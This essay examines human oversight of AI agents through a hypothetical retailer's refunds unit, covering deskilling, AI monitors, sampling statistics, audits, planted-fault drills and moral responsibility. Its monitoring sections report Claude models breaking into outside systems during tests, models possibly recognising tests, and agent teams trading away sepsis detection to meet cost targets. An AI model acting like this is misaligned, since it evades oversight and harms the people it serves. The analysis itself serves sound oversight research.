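A rule that requires human oversight can do harm if nobody checks whether the humans can provide it. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. The policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm works. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability, sometimes by leaving an overseer to take the blame.

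Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A retailer's refunds software won't be put to a public vote, but a consumer regulator could reasonably ask the retailer for evidence that its overseer catches faults, instead of accepting the overseer's job title as proof.

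Weak oversight can still be useful. At Citigroup, the trader who had approved a disastrous order was also the only person to notice it. A reviewer who stops one dangerous command in seven is better than no reviewer, unless the company drops other safeguards because it has one.

In *The three-year test* (2026), Vsevolod Shabad, a former security chief in banking and other industries, argues that "accountability and agency travel together". In his view, a person can answer for a decision only if they understood its context, weighed the alternatives and could have chosen differently. Managers who hand their decisions to AI agents can still describe what the agents did, but they can't answer for it. An audit trail doesn't help much, because it records inputs and outputs without showing that anyone understood them.

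His test is whether a senior leader, under hostile questioning and with no preparation or documents, could defend the reasoning behind a significant decision made three years earlier. He cites Danske Bank, whose chief executive resigned in 2018 over a money-laundering scandal. The Danish regulator found that the bank's boards could not answer several of its questions.

Danske is an awkward example because bankers, not machines, made those decisions, and the regulator blamed the boards' ignorance on poor documentation, which is a reason to want better records. The claim about agency is also too strong, because under Bovens's definition managers can answer for decisions they did not make. The refunds director did so for years when clerks settled the claims.

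The director could do that because they could ask the clerks. When agents take over the work, the director still has to answer for it but loses much of the information needed to do so. The director could well pass Shabad's test on the decision to let agents refuse claims based on tracking data alone, if they had thought about it at the time. But to explain why a particular customer got nothing, they would have only the log.

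### Practice, and skills nobody needs

Companies can preserve overseers' skills if they are willing to pay for regular practice. Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or practice on a simulator. She knew of one plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Settling claims by hand one day a month would take only about a twentieth of a refunds overseer's time, but it would mostly give practice in ordinary claims. Bainbridge also pointed out that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of.

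Another reply is that losing some skills does little harm. If AI assistance is always available during a colonoscopy, a doctor's unaided detection rate matters less. Most programmers today can't write the machine code their computers run, because they rely on programs called compilers to translate their instructions into it, and few ever need to check the translation.

A programmer, however, can test a compiler's output against a published specification, and no such specification exists for refunds. The retailer's rules did not cover the customer in hospital, and the agents followed them faithfully while refusing people whose parcels had never arrived. The skills worth keeping are those that help someone realise that a decision is wrong even though it complies with every rule. These skills are hard to identify in advance, and no manager would have listed knowing how a normal morning's calls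 sound as one to preserve.

People may also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will have time, because agents are improving so quickly. They also argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The habits of experienced Claude Code users suggest that some adaptation is already happening. But users can interrupt only when something looks wrong, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study thought most of the defects they missed looked fine.

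### One staff generation later

The retailer's first overseers will probably be good at the job because they will be former clerks. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If the retailer keeps ten of its clerks as overseers and one in seven leaves each year, half will have left after four and a half years and eight after ten years, replaced by people who have never settled a claim.

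Shabad expects the same of analytical jobs in general, though he offers no data. He argues that junior staff learn to use the tools without learning the analysis the tools replace, experienced staff retire, and the generation in between "may not fully form".

The little direct evidence on newcomers is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six doctors, some of whom had trained with AI assistance. The doctors who had trained with AI scored better on measures of quality. The study supports teaching people with AI, though six is a very small sample. It can't show whether someone could learn to judge colonoscopies without ever performing one, because these trainees learned by carrying out examinations themselves.

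New overseers at the retailer would know the agents' habits better than the former clerks did, and would not expect the agents to work as people do. But they would have trouble knowing what a good decision looks like, because the retailer's records of human judgement end on the day the clerks left. Later records show only what the agents did. An overseer who learns the job from those records will tend to regard the agents' usual behaviour as correct, including any mistake the agents have made from the start.

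The retailer would also find it harder to stop the unit. In the first year, the director could switch off the agents and call back enough clerks to keep refunds moving for a week. Ten years later, switching them off would mean paying no refunds, or paying every claim unchecked, while the retailer recruited a hundred people and looked for someone to teach them. The retailer could try to hire experienced clerks from competitors, but they might no longer employ any. The director would therefore need much stronger evidence of a fault before halting the agents.

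## How far AI monitors, audits and drills can replace operators

A director who can't bring back the clerks needs another way to tell when the refunds unit has gone wrong. The retailer can buy software that monitors the agents, pay people to check a sample of finished cases, bring in outsiders to inspect the whole arrangement, or test itself with planted faults. Each method covers part of what the clerks did, and a person still has to understand the results and act on them.

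### What an AI monitor reads

An AI monitor is an AI system that checks the work of other AI systems and raises alarms. In the refunds unit, it might read each claim, the evidence the agent collected and the decision, then score how likely the decision is to be wrong. Cases that score above a threshold go to a person. Unlike a human overseer, the monitor can check all 20,000 decisions a day.

Black-box monitors read an agent's output, including its messages, actions and any written reasoning. White-box monitors read the numbers inside the model as it works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere increasingly worry about black-box monitors, because more capable models do more of their work without writing it down.

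Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from controls that block an action. A delayed check would be enough to catch a wrongly refused request, which a retailer could reverse the same evening, but the retailer would want to block a large payment to a fraudster before the money left.

AI monitors can search a large number of records and still miss an incident. In 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search, in which an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts of model activity and found three incidents. The search had left out some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and staff later found a fourth incident in these, by then seven months old.

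Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed nearly 400 working years. But the first search had failed simply because it did not cover the right records.

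Alarms also take up people's time. If the retailer's monitor wrongly flags 1% of decisions, it produces 200 false alarms a day, which take about 17 hours to handle at five minutes each. Staff may also receive alarms and escalate none of them, as happened at Citigroup. Whoever receives the retailer's alarms must know what a normal delivery record looks like and have the authority to stop refusals from one depot without asking the director.

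### Two monitors that miss the same failures

Adding a second monitor helps less than people tend to expect. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of failures, and the retailer investigates whenever either one raises an alarm. A failure then gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of failures. If their misses are correlated, the formula needs another term:

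chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the miss rate of each monitor, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the monitors always miss the same failures. With p at 0.1 and r at 0.5, the chance that both monitors miss a failure is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

One monitor lets through 100 out of 1,000 failures. Adding a second cuts that to 10 if the two are independent, but only to 55 if they are correlated, because the second then misses 55%, rather than 10%, of the failures the first missed.

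The second monitor also adds up to 200 false alarms a day in the refunds unit. The retailer could reduce false alarms by acting only when both monitors agree, but it would then miss every failure that either monitor missed. It would miss 19% of failures if the monitors' misses are independent and 14.5% if their correlation is 0.5, both higher than the miss rate with one monitor.

Monitors built on the same model are likely to share blind spots, as the AI manager and shopkeeper did in Project Vend. Two different models can also make the same mistake if they read the same data. On the retailer's bad Tuesday, any monitor that relied on the courier's tracking record would have approved all 300 refusals. A monitor that counted complaints by depot would have had a much better chance of catching the problem, even if it were far cruder software.

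Combining different kinds of monitor seems to work. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* summarises research on blocking misuse of chatbots, in which a small classifier reads the chatbot's internal numbers and a language model reads the text. The combination made fewer errors and cost much less to run. To get the same benefit, the retailer needs an engineer who knows what each monitor reads and can tell when two vendors' products run the same check.

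### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

A company can also split a job among several agents and hope that they catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project manager agent divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent.

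In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but they could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 a patient.

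The teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents, which means they missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

The ranking was different on a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on another job.

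Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave problems to others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, discovered harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned part even after seeing harm they would have dealt with alone. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but only 4 points higher after adjustment for these three behaviours. The explanation fits the recommender task less well, because the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap there with only one model.

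Some changes to the team worked much better than others on the sepsis task.

| Change to the ordinary team | Average gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 points |
| Safety lead only | 26 points |
| Safety document only | 15 points |
| Group chat | 12 points, possibly due to chance |

One of the coding agents was the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. Before dividing up the work, the project manager wrote the document setting out what the finished system had to do to be safe. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. In a further test on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar benefit with Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

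The study used only Claude models, and its "less safe" teams were also cheaper because safety and low cost conflicted. An agent acting as safety lead can enforce a target for missed sepsis cases, but a person who understands both the medicine and the budget has to decide how many missed cases a saving is worth.

### What reviewers found at a leading developer

Few companies have more experience monitoring AI agents than Anthropic. In its August 2026 risk report, it argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. The evaluation group METR examined that argument in October.

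In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's assessment as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

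An argument that relies on AI models' limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. It also concerns only catastrophes, and a monitor that can't rule those out may still be good at spotting duplicate refunds.

White-box monitors may eventually fill some of the gap. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey, its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Few people outside the leading laboratories can judge an alarm from such a tool. A retailer that bought one would have to ask the vendor what the alarm meant, even though the vendor's own model would be under suspicion.

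### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the refunds overseer checks 100 random decisions and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, so:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 100 checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%. At 20,000 decisions a day, the unit could be making 600 wrong decisions daily and the overseer would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 100 checks. The 300 wrong refusals on the bad Tuesday were 1.5% of decisions, which is below that bound.

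| Clean random checks | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong decisions a day this allows | Time at five minutes a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 250 hours |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 | 5,000 hours |

The bound assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the reviewer relies on the same tracking page as the agents, even a large clean sample provides almost no evidence about false deliveries. The bound also assumes that the error rate stays the same. The courier changed its codes overnight, so a month of clean checks before that Tuesday would not have bounded the error rate afterwards.

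The overseer can find more errors by sampling only refusals. Of that Tuesday's 2,300 refusals, 300 were wrong, so a random sample of 100 would include about 13 bad ones, compared with one or two in a sample of 100 from all decisions. An overseer who rang the depots about those 100 parcels would probably find the fault by lunchtime. But the overseer would first have to think of checking refusals and suspect that the tracking page might be wrong, and a former clerk is more likely to do both.

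### Utah's staged review

Utah is using this kind of checking to decide how much freedom to give an AI system that prescribes medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state approved a pilot in October 2026 in which Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

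If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, counting one prescription per patient, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients, who get their medicine before a physician reviews the decision, could receive a wrong prescription. One mistake in the first 100 would raise the bound to about 4.7%. After 500 cases with no mistakes, the bound is 0.6%, or 60 wrong prescriptions in every 10,000.

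For acne creams, that may be a reasonable risk. The stages are less useful for catching rare, serious mistakes. A mistake that affects one patient in 5,000 has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing among the first 500. The later checks depend on the weekly sample size. At 20 patients a week, bringing the bound for that period down to 1% would take 15 weeks without a mistake.

Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If the first 250 reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the overall error rate would be 1.2%, but the sample would average little more than one patient per drug. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See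 You Now* describes a much stricter rule, under which physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and later sample about 10% of prescriptions.

In early data reported by TechTarget, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewers mostly agreed with its recommendations, which is encouraging, though some of that agreement may be automation bias.

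The people best able to judge the results don't control the pilot programmes. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

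Six months later, the state approved Nolla's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the terms for 12 months and makes the company fully responsible for monitoring. The board is not a party to it. The state's AI policy office grants the exemption in consultation with the licensing division. If the weekly samples start to show problems, someone in those offices will have to know enough medicine to tighten the review, or listen to physicians who do.

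### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can check the company's reviewers as well as its agents. Nolla's agreement, for example, provides for auditors vetted by the state's AI policy office. They receive patient-level data with identities removed, so they can compare decisions with the rules but presumably can't call patients to ask how the treatment went.

Preparing for an audit can be useful in itself. While assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some transcripts. METR's reviews can also change what a company publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version to reflect METR's updated review.

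Auditors vary a great deal in what they can see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted or vetoed their review, though it did neither. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk team and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

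Better access did not let the public see much more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. Readers still have to take much of this on trust, although they can now rely on METR's word as well as Anthropic's.

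*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards, so an auditor could start work a month before there are standards to check against. The audits will cover the companies that make the models, while the retailer remains responsible for its own refund rules and courier data.

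Auditors who depend on the companies they inspect may be too lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

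Even an independent inspector with constant access can miss a serious fault. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants, yet in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless lining. Photographs taken two years earlier had shown rust-coloured deposits on the lid, but neither the plant's managers nor the regulator acted on them. Despite plenty of oversight, the plant lacked someone who both understood what the rust meant and could keep the reactor shut until workers had cleaned and examined the lid.

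### Planted faults

A company can test its checks by planting faults and counting how many the checks catch. The retailer could invent 20 customers whose parcels are sitting in a depot, mark the parcels as delivered and submit claims. If the monitor catches 18, its measured detection rate is 90%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%.

Planted faults can also show whether two monitors share blind spots. If each monitor misses 10% of faults, each should miss about 20 out of 200 planted faults. Both should miss about two of the same faults if their misses are independent, but about 11 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

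For years, airport security software has added images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags and notified the screener afterwards that it was a test. These images measure screeners' performance and probably also help to maintain it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Real weapons are far rarer than one in a hundred bags, and serious faults are similarly rare in a well-run refunds unit.

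A projected image tests only whether the screener recognises a weapon on the screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers. The retailer should likewise follow a planted claim through to a corrected refund, because a monitor may raise an alarm that nobody answers.

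Good test results are harder to interpret when the system under test is an AI agent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Results also depend on who designs the test. A former clerk would probably think to test what happens when a courier changes its codes, while a security engineer might plant 20 clever frauds.

Someone then has to fix the problems the test exposes. Soon after the 2015 report, the US Secretary of Homeland Security reassigned the acting head of the screening agency. The secretary had the authority to do that without knowing why the searches had failed, but fixing the searches required people who knew why.

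### Running the unit by hand

Manual drills test whether a company could manage without its agents. If the retailer kept ten former clerks as overseers, they could settle about 2,000 claims a day, a tenth of the usual number. A week without the agents would leave 126,000 claims waiting. It is better to learn this in a drill than during a real failure, because someone has to decide in advance which customers come first.

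Nuclear power takes such practice more seriously than most industries. In the United States, licensed reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years, and they train on simulators for faults that most of them will never see. An operator who fails normally comes off licensed duties for retraining. Plants pay for this expensive program even though their control rooms are still staffed.

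Evidence from aviation suggests that the drills should cover mental tasks. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, taking away parts of the automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

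If refunds work is similar, a director would gain little from practising with the payment software. A more useful drill would show them a rise in refusals and a misleading tracking page, and give them an hour to decide whether to stop the unit. The person running the drill must know what a good answer looks like and be senior enough to tell a director that they failed.

### Logs that someone can use

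When something goes wrong, investigators depend on what the system recorded. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light went out when the system signalled the valve to close, so the operators believed for more than two hours that it was shut. Over a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind.

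The retailer's log could mislead in the same way, by repeating the courier's false delivery records. To be useful, it should keep the courier's record as it stood when each decision was made, since the courier may correct it later. It should also show which version of the rules applied and who received any alarm.

Flight recorders are a good model for record-keeping. Newer American airliners must record at least 88 kinds of measurement, including the pilots' control inputs and the movements of the control surfaces, so investigators can distinguish a command from its result. The draft Delaware law on AI-managed companies would also require record-keeping, but that doesn't ensure that anyone can interpret the records.

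Air accident investigators bring in specialists from the airline and the manufacturer, who know what a reading should have been. An investigation into the refused refunds would need similar help. The retailer's engineers could show that every agent had followed the rules. But a programmer at the courier, who changed a few codes on Monday night and has never heard of the refunds unit, might be the best person to explain why the rules gave the wrong answer.

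## Whether anyone is morally responsible for what the unit does

Investigators can establish why the refunds unit went wrong without settling whether anyone deserves blame. In the courier incident on Tuesday, the agents applied the retailer's rules to incorrect data. Blame is harder to assign when the agents have learned the faulty behavior themselves.

Suppose the retailer retrains its agents every week on their past decisions and counts a decision as correct if the customer doesn't dispute it. Customers who write short messages in halting English seldom dispute a refusal, so the agents gradually learn to refuse them more often. Nobody at the retailer wanted this, and no rule mentions how customers write. When a newspaper uncovers the pattern six months later, the unit has been refusing about 50 valid claims a day, or 9,000 in all.

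### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts from ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and whoever operates it according to that specification takes over control of it and, with that control, responsibility for it. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is to blame.

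A machine that keeps learning has no fixed specification. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted that particular wait, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

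In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be to blame if a robot aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would learn. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to bear the blame.

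Put together, the argument runs:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee a particular act of a learning system.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the harm that such an act causes.

Matthias concluded that moral practice and the law would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow went further, arguing that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death and that armies therefore should not use autonomous weapons. Few people would apply so strict a condition to a refunds department, so a gap there might be tolerable, if it exists at all.

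### What each person could have foreseen

Most philosophers accept that blame requires some control and foresight, but they disagree about what a person has to foresee. Nobody could have predicted which customer the agents would refuse on a particular day in March, but a careful designer could have foreseen that rewarding undisputed refusals would teach them to refuse people who don't complain.

The same is true of the number of errors. If tests showed that the agents got 1% of decisions wrong, the owner could expect 73,000 wrong decisions a year without knowing which ones. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. That is fair about any single refusal, but a board needs the statistic to decide whether to expose customers to the risk. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such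 lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

Philosophers call this kind of reply tracing, because it traces blame to an earlier choice that the person did control. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but chose to drink. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reason similarly about a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon that then kills civilians. They are less sure about developers, who have less say over whether anyone uses the system.

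Tracing leads to several people in the refunds unit.

| Person | What they chose | What they could have foreseen | What might excuse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | To replace clerks with agents that learn | That some refusals would be wrong | They asked for evidence about errors and acted on it |
| Designer | To count undisputed decisions as correct | That the agents would learn to refuse people who don't complain | They gave a clear warning, which the retailer ignored |
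| Director | To remove the clerks and keep nobody in touch with refused customers | That faults would go unnoticed | They asked for staff, and the board said no |
| Overseer | Which claims to open | Very little, since each refusal looked reasonable | They could not see the pattern or change the training |

The director is more to blame for how long the fault lasted than for how it began. At ten minutes a call, one employee could ring 40 refused customers a day. About 2,000 customers were refused each day, 50 of them wrongly, so the caller would reach roughly one wrongly refused customer a day and have about ten cases to compare after a fortnight. If the caller then spotted what those cases had in common, the damage would have stopped at about 700 claims. The other 8,300 customers went without their money because the director removed a hundred clerks without keeping one to make these calls.

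Kiener (2025) argues that the problem AI creates is better described as an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the same harm, than as a gap. Even so, they can all refuse to accept blame because each has an excuse. The owner relied on the designer, the designer assumed that the retailer would check the results, and the director had a budget to meet. But each of them can be fully to blame even though others are too, just as two people who push a car off a cliff can each be fully to blame.

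Other critics reject the responsibility gap on more general grounds. Tigard disagrees in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) both with pessimists who want to halt such systems and with optimists who want to bridge the gap, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks believers in the gap to explain more clearly when it arises and why it would matter.

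*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) links the disagreement to an older one about resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes. Some philosophers think being responsible consists in being someone whom others can fittingly resent or thank. Others think resentment is fitting only if the person is already responsible. If responsibility depends on people's attitudes, a change in how they respond to AI could close a responsibility gap. Otherwise, the refused customers may have nobody to blame, however angry they are.

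Tracing mostly works in the refunds case, because the designer and the director each made a choice whose risks they could have foreseen. The case would be harder if the designer had used a sensible measure, the director had hired the caller, and the agents had still learned something harmful that nobody found for months.

### Whether the software or the company can bear blame

Some philosophers question whether the machine is beyond blame. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that it is incoherent to think a weapon could make genuine decisions but bear no responsibility for them. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a good answer, since children plainly make decisions for which they don't bear full blame.

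List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, approaches the question through companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the harm. List argues that the company itself could have borne responsibility, in addition to its members. An organisation can have goals and act on them, and its decisions may not be those of any single member.

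List holds that an entity can bear responsibility only if it can judge right from wrong and act on that judgement, has access to the relevant information, and controls its choice. He thinks some companies meet these conditions, partly because they have ethics committees and compliance departments. He sees no reason in principle why software could not meet them too, though in 2021 he thought existing systems might not.

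Today's models are closer to meeting the first of those conditions, since they can readily explain why it is wrong to refuse honest customers for being quiet. The refunds agents would still fail the information condition, because each handled one claim at a time and none had data showing which customers the unit was refusing.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, objects that a machine is like a person who has been secretly manipulated, because its designers determine the beliefs and desires behind its choices. The objection does not apply to companies, because their members are people who can choose freely. Courtenage allows that a machine might be responsible if its design is loose enough. This makes the boundary hard to draw, because parents and teachers also shape people's beliefs and desires, and nobody can say exactly how much influence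 is too much.

Even if an agent could deserve blame, blaming it would not compensate the customers, because it has no money to pay them. List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system or its legal representatives are fit to be held responsible, possibly backed by assets or insurance. He wants to prevent companies from escaping blame by claiming that "the algorithm did it". Treating software as a possible culprit may encourage that excuse. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who were used to AI agents on their organisation charts took less responsibility when the researchers called the software an employee.

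List's argument about companies is more useful here than his argument about machines. The retailer had a procedure that rewarded silence and none for hearing from the people it refused. People can blame the retailer for that without believing its software is a moral agent. But if they blame only the retailer, the director and the designer may carry the same habits into their next jobs.

### Four gaps, with different remedies

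Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps that AI can create or widen:

- A **culpability gap** exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.
- A **moral accountability gap** exists when people can't explain their own decisions to those affected, such as a doctor who can't give the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis.
- A **public accountability gap** exists when citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency, perhaps because a private contractor built the software and won't disclose how it works.
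- An **active responsibility gap** exists when people who design or use a system don't recognise a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

These gaps can occur separately. The newspaper might correctly blame the director, which would close the culpability gap, while a customer who asks why she was refused a refund still gets no reason that anyone at the retailer understands. If the unit handled state benefits instead of refunds, the lack of an explanation would also be a failure of public accountability.

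In the refunds unit, the active responsibility gap came first. The designer thought fairness to customers was the retailer's concern, and the retailer assumed the designer had tested for it. If either had asked the other, the other gaps might never have arisen.

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Software that explains its decisions may help an expert reconstruct a refusal months later without helping anyone prevent it. Paying victims without requiring proof of fault compensates them, but a rich company may treat the payments as a cost of doing business.

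Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favor designing the whole arrangement, including the people in it, for "meaningful human control". The system should respond to the reasons of the people it serves and affects. For each of its relevant actions, at least one person should know what the system can and can't do, understand that others may hold them responsible, and be able to meet that responsibility.

It matters that one person has all of this. In the proposal's example of an automated car, the managers may be technically able to prevent accidents but lack the motivation, while the drivers have the motivation but lack the skill. At the retailer, the designer understands the training measure but never speaks to customers. The overseer, a former clerk, would recognise an unfair refusal from a phone call but has never heard of the training measure. The proposal is still a sketch and doesn't settle how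 much knowledge is enough.

### Blame for the nearest person

When a failure becomes public, people often want someone to punish. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), John Danaher warned that they may punish a scapegoat if neither the machine nor any human is a fitting target.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) helps to predict who will be blamed when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for the system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. This person is usually the human operator closest to the failure.

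One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The official report described a combination of causes, including the pilots' training and the feedback they got from the aircraft's systems, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

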